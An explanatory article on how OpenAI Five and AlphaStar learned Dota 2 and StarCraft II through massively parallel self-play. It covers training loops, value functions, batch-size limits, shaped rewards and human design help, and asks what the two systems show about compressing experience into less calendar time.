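# OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as evidence on compressed experience

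## What are OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and why do they bear on how fast machines can learn?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are programs that learned to play two of the most difficult competitive video games at or near the level of the best human professionals. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019 to play Dota 2, a game for two teams of five. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game that people usually play one-on-one, and published its final results in October 2019. Both programs learned from thousands of games running at the same time on large computer clusters.

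People learn such games slowly. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, notes that playing the board game Go well takes years of training, and that China, Korea and Japan have schools for it. OpenAI Five went from random play to beating the world champions in ten months. According to OpenAI (2019), it played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 in that time.

Experience of this sort is compressed, meaning that a large amount is gathered in a short calendar time by running many simulated copies at once. Most human learning rests on serial experience, in which each step depends on what the previous step taught. An apprentice builder pours a foundation in autumn, finds the crack in spring and pours the next one differently. Twenty years of this give perhaps twenty lessons. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar seem to offer a way to avoid that wait, which is why people often cite them in arguments about how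 fast machines could learn human work.

### How a program learns by playing

Both systems use reinforcement learning, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field describes as learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward and less likely to repeat those that led to less. In these two systems the surroundings are a game, and an episode is one game played from the start to a win or loss.

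The policy, the part of the agent that plays, is in both systems a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in what the agent has observed so far and puts out a probability for each possible action. The program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million of these numbers, according to the full technical account of the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). Five copies of the network ran side by side, one for each player on the team.

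OpenAI Five and AlphaStar go straight from what they have observed to an action. A classic chess program, as Plaat explains, first tries out sequences of future moves and scores the positions they lead to. Because the two agents don't search ahead in this way, any foresight they have must already be in the network when the game begins.

The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from the present situation. AlphaStar's case is the easier one to follow. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the expected reward at any moment is

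V = P(win) − P(loss).

If draws are rare enough to ignore, an estimate of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. Suppose the agent attacks and the estimate rises to 0.5. Things have gone better than expected, and training can make the actions behind the attack more probable straight away, without waiting for the end of the game. With no such estimate, one win or loss at the end would have to serve as the verdict on thousands of separate decisions. (OpenAI Five also received shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate results such as gathering resources.)

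OpenAI Five and AlphaStar got their opponents through self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the final version that October, traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992. One attraction of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five's characters wandered aimlessly about the map in the first games, that some basic ideas of the game appeared after several hours, and that the agent was consistently using ordinary human strategies after several days. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. AlphaStar used a more elaborate league of current and frozen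 agents that trained against one another, and it started from recorded human games, whereas OpenAI Five started from nothing.

Self-play also removes the need for human opponents. When computers run both the game and the opponent, the amount of practice depends only on how many computers someone is willing to pay for. Compressing experience on this scale would hardly be possible otherwise.

### The two games

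In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, a "hero", and gathers gold to make it stronger. The game ends when one team destroys the main structure in the other's base. In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, builds up an economy and an army, and loses when all their buildings are gone. Players choose one of three "races", Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and mechanics.

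Dota 2 and StarCraft II players cannot see everything their opponents are doing. In this respect the games are closer to poker, where each player holds hidden cards, than to chess and Go, which are games of perfect information because both players can see the whole position. A Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and a StarCraft II player has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building.

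The games also involve far more decisions than board games. A Dota 2 game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 steps a game. AlphaStar's games lasted around ten minutes, though *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of an earlier version, says that StarCraft II games can last up to an hour. The figures below come from Berner and colleagues for the first three games and from Vinyals and colleagues for StarCraft II.

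| Game | Decisions per game | Options at each decision | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 | no |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 | no |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | yes |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10^26 | yes |

These numbers depend a good deal on how one counts. In 2018 OpenAI put a chess game at 40 moves, presumably counting a move by each side as one, and gave about 1,000 valid actions per step for Dota 2. More importantly, steps in different games are not equivalent. One step of OpenAI Five covers 0.133 seconds of play, and OpenAI pointed out that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, whereas almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. Playing 20,000 steps rather than 80 makes it hard for a learning program to work out what it did right, because thousands of later decisions can obscure the effect of a good one, but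 it does not take 250 times as much planning.

### The record

The matches that people cite took place over about fourteen months.

- **22 and 23 August 2018.** OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in Vancouver. The first, against the professional team paiN Gaming, lasted about 51 minutes; the second, against a side of Chinese star players, lasted 45. By the account in OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.
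- **December 2018.** AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. After another week of training it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest players in the world, by the same score on 19 December. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019. MaNa won a later exhibition match against a prototype that had trained for only seven days.
- **13 April 2019.** OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0.
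- **18 to 21 April 2019.** OpenAI opened the program to the public in an event called Arena. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games.
- **30 October 2019.** DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's official online service, with all three races, and that its ratings stood above those of 99.8% of ranked players.

Two games are a small sample, even against a team as good as OG. OpenAI ran Arena to see whether a large number of public players could find ways to beat the program reliably. In calculating the 99.4% win rate, Berner and colleagues counted games that the human side abandoned as wins for the program, and these made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. Without them, the program had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%, so the conclusion barely changes. The larger reservation is that OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117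 heroes.

AlphaStar's final version played the full game and earned a high rating, but it did not win a title. About 90,000 players were active enough on the European server to hold a rank, so the top 0.2% was about 180 people. The final agents played only 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions do not measure how easily someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it. An early version that knew only Protoss beat TLO 5–0, but TLO was a Zerg professional and played that match with Protoss. He was still a Grandmaster-level Protoss player.

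### Three claims that are easy to merge

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar may show that many games played in parallel can replace years of sequential experience, depending on what "replace" means. People who cite the two systems often switch between claims of very different strength.

Strong evidence supports the most modest claim, that parallel play can produce expert skill in a game. Two organisations, using somewhat different methods, built systems that beat professional players in two different games. The systems' skill is hard to dispute, though one can argue over how much human help went into each. AlphaStar is the weaker example of learning from play alone because it started from human games.

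A bolder claim is that parallel play can produce long-range strategy, meaning decisions that pay off only many minutes later. OpenAI made this claim in June 2018, when it wrote that its results indicated that reinforcement learning could yield long-term planning at a large but achievable scale, without fundamental advances. This was contrary to what its own researchers had expected when they began. Winning alone does not establish the claim, because an agent could also win through fast reactions, very exact control of its units, or repeating openings that people had already worked out. Telling these apart requires looking at how the agents played and at what happened when researchers changed the training. Even then, "long-range" means only within a single game, usually less than an hour, because the agents never learned from consequences that came after the game ended.

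Neither project tested whether the same method would succeed where consequences are slow and nobody can simulate them, which is the claim that matters most for predictions about AI at work. Vinyals and colleagues listed personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as areas that share StarCraft II's difficulties, and suggested that general-purpose learning methods may have a substantial effect on real-world problems. Berner and colleagues hypothesised something narrower, that their methods can solve any two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it in parallel. Very little paid work fits that description. Berner and colleagues conceded that the massive amounts of experience their program needed "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". They added that this limitation might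 be less severe than it seems, since OpenAI had also trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation and then run it on a physical robot.

Sceptics also stress that learning this fast depends on simulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that people learn almost everything important through serial, real-time experience, and that accurate simulations are what let game-playing agents learn faster. Jeen (2025), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, grants that reinforcement learning far exceeds human ability where new data is easy to simulate, but observes that for many of society's problems it is not. One can train a simulator on existing records, but Jeen objects that it is only ever approximately right and can be badly wrong about situations the records do not contain.

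A learner that could study the foundations at a thousand building sites after one winter would know more than the apprentice builder. But it would still have had only one chance to see how its own decisions turned out and try something different. To get the second winter sooner, it would need a simulation of soil, frost and concrete good enough to trust. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents didn't have this problem because they trained on the actual game software.

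## How were centuries of play packed into months, and what still had to happen in sequence?

OpenAI reported that Dota 2 takes milliseconds to compute one frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go program. A processor can compute only so many frames per second, whether it runs one game quickly or several slowly, and OpenAI ran its training games at about half the speed at which people play. The centuries of play therefore had to come from running many games at once.

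### OpenAI Five's training loop

Several pools of machines shared the work and ran continuously, without waiting for one another. In the account that Berner and colleagues give, the cycle goes like this:

1. Ordinary processors (CPUs), between 80,000 and 172,800 of them, run the games. Halving the speed let OpenAI fit slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines, so the total amount of play went up a little.
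2. On every fourth frame, each game passes its observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs). These run the policy on about 60 sets of observations at a time and send back the actions. One such decision is a timestep.
3. After 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of game time, the machine running the game sends off a record of that segment. At half speed this happens about once a minute. The game carries on.
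4. A separate pool of 480 to 1,536 GPUs learns from the records. Each GPU draws 120 random samples from its own store, every sample being 16 timesteps long, and works out a gradient: a list of small changes to the network's numbers that would make the better actions more probable. The system averages the gradients from all the GPUs and applies the result to the network. This is one gradient step, and the play that goes into it is the batch. At full scale a batch held about 3 million timesteps.
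5. After 32 gradient steps, the learning GPUs publish a new parameter version to a central store, and the GPUs that choose actions collect it.

A 45-minute game takes 90 minutes at half speed. A new version of the model appeared roughly every 70 seconds, so about 75 successive versions would play parts of the same game. Learning from the game records accounted for only about 30% of the cost. Running the games accounted for another 30%, choosing the actions 30%, and everything else the remaining 10%.

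The learning rule, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is designed to change the policy in small steps. It compares an action's probability under the current policy with its probability when the game was played. Once that probability has risen or fallen by more than about 20%, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. The steps are small because recorded games contain only the situations that the old policy got into. An agent that has changed a lot will get into different ones, and it needs new games to learn from them.

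### Learning before the game is over

A training game could take up to two hours, so if OpenAI had trained only on complete games played by the latest version of the model, it could have made one update every two hours. Its early system also collected whole games, but it kept updating the model while they were being played. The data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps out of date when it arrived, and Berner and colleagues write that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive".

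What made short segments usable was the value function. Write r for the reward at one timestep, V for the value estimate before it and V′ for the estimate after it. The surprise at that timestep is

δ = r + γV′ − V,

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the estimate is 2.0, the agent then earns a reward of 0.3, and the new estimate is 2.2. Leaving γ aside, the surprise is 0.3 + 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.5. The new estimate stands in for everything still to come.

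To judge an action, OpenAI added up the surprises that followed it, shrinking each by a further 5% for every timestep of delay. A surprise 20 timesteps (2.7 seconds) later counts about 36% as much as an immediate one, and a surprise 100 timesteps (13 seconds) later counts less than 1% as much. Cutting the record off after 256 timesteps therefore loses little, but nearly all long-range learning depends on the value function. When moving a hero helps win a fight three minutes later, training can credit the move only if the value estimate rises within a few seconds of it.

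Most segments don't contain the end of a game, so an estimate trained on them has to learn indirectly who wins. Berner and colleagues explain the method most clearly for a related part of the network, which predicts the probability of winning. For the last segment of a game, the right answer is 1 or 0. For any earlier segment, training treats the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the right answer. Information about what wins thus spreads back from the end of the game one segment at a time. A 45-minute game has about 80 segments, so in the simplest case it takes about 80 rounds of training before results affect predictions about the opening. These rounds have to happen in sequence, but they are few compared with the full training run, which produced about 220,000 versions. By version 5,000 of a later training run, when the agent still played badly, its predictions already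 gave some idea of which situations lead to a win.

A good value function mattered a great deal to AlphaStar too. During training, DeepMind let the value function see both sides of the game, while the policy could see only its own. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect on one map, with Protoss only and against fixed opponents. Agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, while agents whose value function saw only their own side won 22%. How much an agent learns evidently depends on how well the value function can judge a position partway through a game, as well as on the number of games.

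### How many games at once

OpenAI put the average at 250 years of Dota 2 a day. That is 250 × 365 = 91,250 days of play for every day on the calendar, which would take 91,250 simultaneous games at normal speed. At half speed it takes twice as many:

250 × 365 × 2 = 182,500 games at once.

The June 2018 figure of 180 years of play a day works out to about 131,000 simultaneous games if they also ran at half speed. OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores at the time, or about one per game.

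OpenAI Five played 45,000 years in 180 days of training, an average of 250 years a day. The rest of the ten calendar months was lost to restarts and to going back to earlier versions. Averaged over all ten months, the rate was about 150 years a day. The total also depends on what counts as a year of play. If each of a team's five heroes counted separately, 180 years a day would become 900.

AlphaStar's published figures describe two versions of the system. The version DeepMind announced in January 2019 trained for 14 days, and each agent in its league experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II. That is about 14 years of play a day, equivalent to some 5,200 games running at once at normal speed. The final version trained for 44 days, with 12 agents learning at the same time. Each agent had 16,000 matches running, for a total of 192,000 at once.

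By a rough estimate, each agent in the final version of AlphaStar trained on about 2,200 years of play. The learning machines for each agent processed about 50,000 timesteps a second for 44 days, and each timestep covered an average of 0.37 seconds of the game. Since AlphaStar used every record twice, the amount of new play may have been half the total.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, January 2019 | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
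|---|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 180 | 14 | 44 |
| Games at once | about 180,000 (estimate) | about 5,200 per agent (estimate) | 16,000 per agent, 192,000 in all |
| Play collected | about 45,000 years | up to 200 years per agent | roughly 1,100 to 2,200 years per agent (estimate) |

### The part that stayed serial

Even when a simulation runs at large scale, at least one barrier remains, which is the number of times the network has to change before it plays well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, was more optimistic. In remarks quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, he said that with a simulation that runs at large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this".

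By 5 April 2019, eight days before it beat OG, OpenAI Five had gone through 220,076 parameter versions. At 32 gradient steps per version, that is about 7 million steps, or one every 2.2 seconds of training. Each step started from the network the previous step had produced, so extra machines could add more play to a step but could not run the steps in parallel.

OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of games across 220,000 versions, or about 75 days of play per version. Those 75 days took place in little more than a minute, during which no game could benefit from what was happening in the others. OpenAI Five therefore still learned in a very long series of steps, each drawing on about 75 days of play. AlphaStar's training was similar. The machines playing its games fetched new parameters every 10 seconds, or about 380,000 times over 44 days.

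OpenAI faced this trade-off between width and length after its defeats at The International in Vancouver in August 2018. It had already put the vast majority of the project's computing power into a single training run, so it could not make the run much wider and trained for longer instead. The agent that lost in Vancouver had gone through fewer than 92,000 versions. The agent that later beat OG had gone through 220,000, and it won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of longer training, because OpenAI also enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters a few days after the defeats, and it played the test games on the newest release of Dota 2, which only the later agent had trained on.

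### Bigger batches, older data and reused data

Berner and colleagues tested how much playing more games at once could shorten the sequence. A full-size run was too expensive to repeat, so they used smaller runs of about a week each. The baseline used 64 GPUs for learning, 6,400 CPUs and a batch of 122,880 timesteps. When they doubled the batch, they also doubled almost everything else so that the extra data came from new games.

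OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from the results of games between agents. Random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the agent that beat OG scored 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of the time.

Making the batch eight times as large cut the number of parameter versions the agent needed to reach TrueSkill 175 by a factor of about 2.5. But each version used eight times as much play, so the agent needed about 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 times as much experience to reach the same skill. That trade makes sense when time is scarcer than money. Berner and colleagues estimated that a full-scale run that took two months with the larger batch would have taken at least five with the smaller one.

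These results are less conclusive than they look. TrueSkill 175 is an early stage of training, far below a professional team. The speed-up was larger at 175 than at 100, and OpenAI expected it to keep growing as the problem became harder. OpenAI also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, for every batch size. Larger batches usually allow larger steps, so tuning the learning rate might have recovered some of the missing speed-up. Repeating every experiment was too expensive, and four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points.

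Old data did more harm than the team had expected. They had assumed that a delay of a few minutes would hardly matter in a project lasting months, because each gradient step was so small. To test this, they held records in a queue before the learning GPUs could use them. Learning slowed markedly when the records were about 8 model versions old. The final system aimed to keep them between 0 and 1 versions old.

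Berner and colleagues also tried eliminating staleness by making the machines wait for fresh games before every update. The agent needed about as many versions to reach TrueSkill 150 as it did under the usual system, which never waited, but it took nearly three times as long.

In the remaining experiment, the team tested reuse by cutting the number of machines playing games to a half, a quarter and an eighth while the learning GPUs kept the same pace, so each record was used more often. Using records two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the machines, each record was used about six times on average, and the agent seemed to get stuck below TrueSkill 75, worse than the hand-written program. Fewer machines also meant fewer different games, so repetition may not be the only cause. Still, the finding rules out playing less and training more on each game as a way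 to save on simulation. Unlike a builder, who can think about one cracked foundation for years, OpenAI Five needed new experience after using each record about once.

AlphaStar replayed every record twice and used a correction for old data. For each recorded action, the correction compares its probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that played the game. If the action has become less probable, the record counts for less. DeepMind found this inefficient in StarCraft II, where different actions often have the same effect, so a record can look more outdated than it is. In the same simplified set-up, agents with this correction alone won 49% of their games on average. Two further changes to the learning rule raised that to 82%. How well an agent can learn from old and reused data therefore depends partly on the learning method.

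### Why extra games eventually stop helping

In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) developed a theory of when a larger batch is worth using, and tested it with help from OpenAI's Dota team. A batch is a sample of the experience the agent might have had, so the gradient computed from it is an estimate. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy and adding data makes each training step much better, but adding data barely helps once the estimate is accurate.

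They called the batch size at which one situation turns into the other the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here G is the true gradient, the one an unlimited amount of data would give, and |G|² is its squared length. The term tr(Σ) adds up how much each component of the gradient varies from one piece of data to the next. With the best possible step size, the progress made in one step with a batch of size B is

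progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B).

In a hypothetical network with a single adjustable number, the true gradient is 1, but an estimate from one timestep is typically off by 100. The variance is 100² = 10,000, and the noise scale is 10,000 ÷ 1² = 10,000 timesteps.

| Timesteps in the batch | Typical error (true gradient = 1) | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
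| 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps makes each step about nine times as useful, but going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 requires ten times as much play and makes each step less than 10% more useful.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the amount of data E needed to reach a given level of skill:

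(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the fewest steps the run would need with unlimited data in every step, and E_min is the least data it would need with no limit on the number of steps. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale, which is easy to measure, usually predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

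S_min is the part of learning that must happen in sequence, however many games are played in parallel. OpenAI Five's results allow a rough estimate of its size. By the formula, a 2.5-fold speed-up from an eightfold larger batch implies a critical batch of about 270,000 timesteps early in training. For the five-player game, McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of 100,000 at the start of training, which is reasonably close given the untuned learning rates. Their average over training was 24 million. If that applied to OpenAI Five, even a batch of 3 million was well below the useful limit, and making it eight times larger would have sped up training 4.5-fold rather than 2.5-fold. This supports the expectation that larger batches help more later in training. On the same assumption, unlimited parallel games would have cut the number of steps about ninefold, from 7 million to around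 800,000, which would still take about 20 days at 2.2 seconds a step.

This estimate is not very reliable. The team took its measurements on an earlier agent and lacked the resources to measure the critical batch size of the five-player game directly. In the one-against-one version of Dota 2, they measured an average critical batch size of 3 million, ten times the 300,000 estimated from the noise scale.

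The noise scale plausibly grows during training because the agent's mistakes become subtler. Early on, a few games are enough to expose gross mistakes. Later, a better choice might raise the chance of winning only from 50% to 51%, and it would take something like 10,000 games to tell that apart from luck by wins and losses alone. For the same reason, McCandlish and colleagues expected noise scales to be larger in tasks with rare rewards or long delays. The 10,000 games can all be played at the same time, because none of them depends on the others.

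They also noticed that Dota 2 had a noise scale roughly a thousand times that of Atari games, but the number of training steps did not grow nearly as much. They suggested that much of the extra computation that harder problems require may be able to run in parallel. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for compressed experience, because it implies that a harder task needs more play per training step rather than many more steps. But it is a single comparison between two kinds of video game, both of which have a simulator that can supply the extra play.

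Some of the training in self-play also has to happen in sequence, because OpenAI Five could not practise against strong opponents until it had become strong itself. Even a million games between beginners would mainly have taught it how to beat beginners.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Group Policy Gradient* (2025) found much the same trade-off in small control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents generally did better with more parallel copies when the number of updates was the same, but when the total amount of experience was the same, fewer copies and more updates generally worked better.

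Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to problems. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models learned about equally well per answer with batches of 64 to 1,024 problems. The largest of these batches therefore needed roughly a sixteenth as many updates as the smallest, which is the best possible result for parallel learning. The gains diminished at 2,048 and 4,096 problems.

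*Two Clocks* (2026) compared batches that differed by a factor of eight and used the same formula to derive the critical batch, which was about 9,300 at the lowest learning rate and 1,900 at a rate ten times higher. So the limit for a given task isn't fixed, and whoever sets up the training can move it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) proposes starting with a small batch and enlarging it as learning becomes more stable, which fits the growth of the noise scale in Dota 2.

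A larger batch of experience can come from more copies of the agent or from longer stretches of play by each copy. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) compared the two at equal batch sizes, on simulated tasks in which an agent had to reach goals while respecting a safety limit. Adding copies that each contributed only 10 timesteps usually earned more reward than keeping 2,000 copies and letting each play for longer. These stretches are segments sent off for learning, like OpenAI Five's 34 seconds, and the episodes themselves did not become shorter. The result therefore doesn't show whether many short experiences are better than a few long ones, or whether practice at short tasks prepares an agent for long ones.

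Short segments can hurt learning if all the copies start together, because each batch then covers only one stage of the task. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better learning when the copies start at different times. McCandlish and colleagues had similarly moved each copy of their Atari games forward by a random number of steps at the beginning.

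The most parallel of these experiments is *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel* (2026), which used the same learning rule as OpenAI Five with up to a million copies of a task. The best results came from keeping each gradient step the same and taking more steps per round of play. Used this way, extra copies make each round of learning more reliable but add calculations that must run in sequence within the round.

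The noise scale does not predict the best batch size for every kind of reinforcement learning. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the two in methods that learn how valuable each action is and use those values to choose actions. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained a policy directly, the case McCandlish and colleagues studied.

The prospects for training on stale data have improved since 2019. *GAC* (2026) trained language models on answers that were 16 versions old. Ordinary training lost accuracy at that staleness and collapsed at 32 versions. With a correction to the gradients, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a staleness of 16 scored 53.7% across seven reasoning tests, against 53.8% for the same model trained on fresh answers. *DORA* (2026) examined much milder delays. Answers that were one version old seemed worse than fresh ones, with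 55.6% correct against 58.9%, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, so a new version is more likely to appear before the model finishes writing. This shows that slightly old answers are as good as fresh ones, but not that a model learns as much from them. A version can also cover different amounts of training in different systems, and eight of OpenAI Five's versions covered 256 gradient steps.

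### Comparison with a professional's practice

The 45,000 years can be compared with the time a person needs to become a professional. The usual figure comes from an interview Brockman gave The Verge in June 2018, which The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches* reproduces and BGR also reported. Brockman said that if a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional, OpenAI's agents "play 100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". A lifetime here means the practice it takes to become a professional. At 180 years a day, or about 1.6 million hours, the agents played between 79 and 131 such lifetimes daily.

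A professional needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 394 million hours, or 20,000 to 33,000 times as many. The saving in calendar time was far smaller. A person practising eight hours a day needs about four to seven years, roughly 8 to 14 times as long as the 180 days OpenAI Five trained.

OpenAI Five took at least as many rounds of learning as a person does. A professional who trains for 12,000 to 20,000 hours plays some 16,000 to 27,000 games of 45 minutes. OpenAI Five went through 220,000 versions, or about ten for each of those games. People learn during games as well as between them, so the two counts are not equivalent, but there is no sign that parallel play reduced the number of rounds. It shortened each round to about a minute, while a person has to play for most of an hour to find out who wins.

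All of this rests on an offhand estimate of what a professional needs. Human players also have advantages that OpenAI Five lacked. Someone new to Dota 2 already knows what a team is and why one might retreat, and can watch an expert play or ask a teammate why a fight went wrong.

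## How much did the agents owe to human design and human games?

OpenAI Five's designers built into its training a good deal of the kind of guidance a human player might get from teammates. They chose which events in a game to reward as progress, wrote fixed rules for some decisions, and altered the practice games so that the agent would encounter situations it had been missing. AlphaStar got most of its help from recordings of human games. Vinyals and colleagues, who built AlphaStar, mention OpenAI Five's handcrafted rewards and hard-coded parts, while Berner and colleagues, who built OpenAI Five, mention that AlphaStar learned what to build using statistics from human replays.

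### Rewards on the way to a win

OpenAI Five's shaped reward was a list of results that Dota 2 players generally regard as good or bad, each with a number attached. Team members drew it up at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it only slightly afterwards. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | every hero on the team |
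| Taking all the health of the enemy's main building | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, deep in the enemy base | +6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | +2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | the hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero that dies |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill already bring so much reward that the designers wanted to reduce the total.

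By these numbers, a hero that collects 1,000 gold early in the game earns 6 points, more than it gets for the win itself. An agent could conceivably learn to get rich instead of winning. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so two teams that both sit and collect gold at the same rate gain nothing. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on:

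reward × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. After 40 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.8 points, while a win is still worth 5. OpenAI's reason for the shrinking was that heroes become very powerful late in the game, and the large rewards they earn then would have drowned out anything the agent could learn about the opening.

The five heroes also had to share the credit. OpenAI controlled this with a number τ between 0 and 1, which it called team spirit:

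r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Here ρ_i is what hero i earned by itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and r_i is the reward hero i receives. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it gets 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each, and with τ = 1, all five get 2. Full sharing fits the real aim, which is for the team to win, but it also rewards a hero standing idle on the other side of the map. That makes it hard for an untrained agent to learn which actions helped. OpenAI therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In short test runs, τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning, but τ = 0.5 soon overtook it.

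To see what the shaped reward contributed, OpenAI trained a small-scale agent on only the win or loss at the end of each game. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, about 50 points above the hand-written program and 100 below the agent that beat OG. The gap to the OG agent exaggerates the value of the shaped reward, since that agent trained for far longer and with much bigger batches. Other small runs that used the shaped reward are a fairer comparison, and they got past 175. The win-only agent also needed much more play to reach a given level. After watching its games, the team thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, close to the only reward it received.

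An earlier test gave a similar result. In 2018, OpenAI trained a version of its one-against-one bot that was rewarded only for winning, and it learned about ten times more slowly than the ordinary version. It reached a semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 compared with 90 for the best bot. So the shaped reward greatly reduced the experience needed, but an agent could become fairly good without it. OpenAI never trained a win-only agent at full scale, so it is unknown whether one could have beaten OG.

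### Decisions the network never made

OpenAI Five followed hand-written rules for some decisions to the end. Human players choose which of a Dota 2 hero's four special abilities to strengthen as the hero gains experience, and what equipment to buy. OpenAI Five's heroes did both in a fixed order. Another rule determined which items they carried ready for use, and a simple program steered the courier, which brings purchases from the shop.

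In August 2017 the professional player Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot after buying a magic wand unusually early, which the bot had never faced. OpenAI then added that purchase to the list its bots could use in training, and described the whole approach as self-play with small amounts of "coaching" (*More on Dota 2*, 2017).

OpenAI believed that the later five-player agent would have played better without the scripts. Most of the scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few kinds of action, and handing over another was risky. One such action was buyback, paying gold to revive a dead hero at once. When OpenAI first let the network control buyback, it did worse than the script had. Because every copy of the agent now misused buyback, the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it, and its overall skill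 fell. The team solved this by giving the network control of buyback in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

Sometimes the engineers found a fault by watching the agents play. OpenAI Five often dropped its wards, devices that reveal part of the map, in whatever direction it was walking. OpenAI (2018) explains that one part of the network chose both where to walk and where to place a ward, and the team suspected that this part had specialised mainly in walking. They split it into two copies so that each could specialise in one task.

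Human games played almost no role in OpenAI Five's training. In 2017 OpenAI had collected 5.8 million replays of expert games, thinking that a five-player agent might begin by imitating them. Those replays contain about 500 years of Dota 2, which equals two days of OpenAI Five's self-play. The final system used human games only to vary each hero's fixed shopping list during training, when it sometimes swapped items for others that people usually buy for that hero.

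Limiting the game to 17 heroes removed much of its variety. There are 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from all 117. The small pool also let OpenAI hand the choice of heroes, an important part of professional play, to a conventional search program. The program looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for every possible match-up and picked the hero that gave its team the best chance against the opponents' strongest reply.

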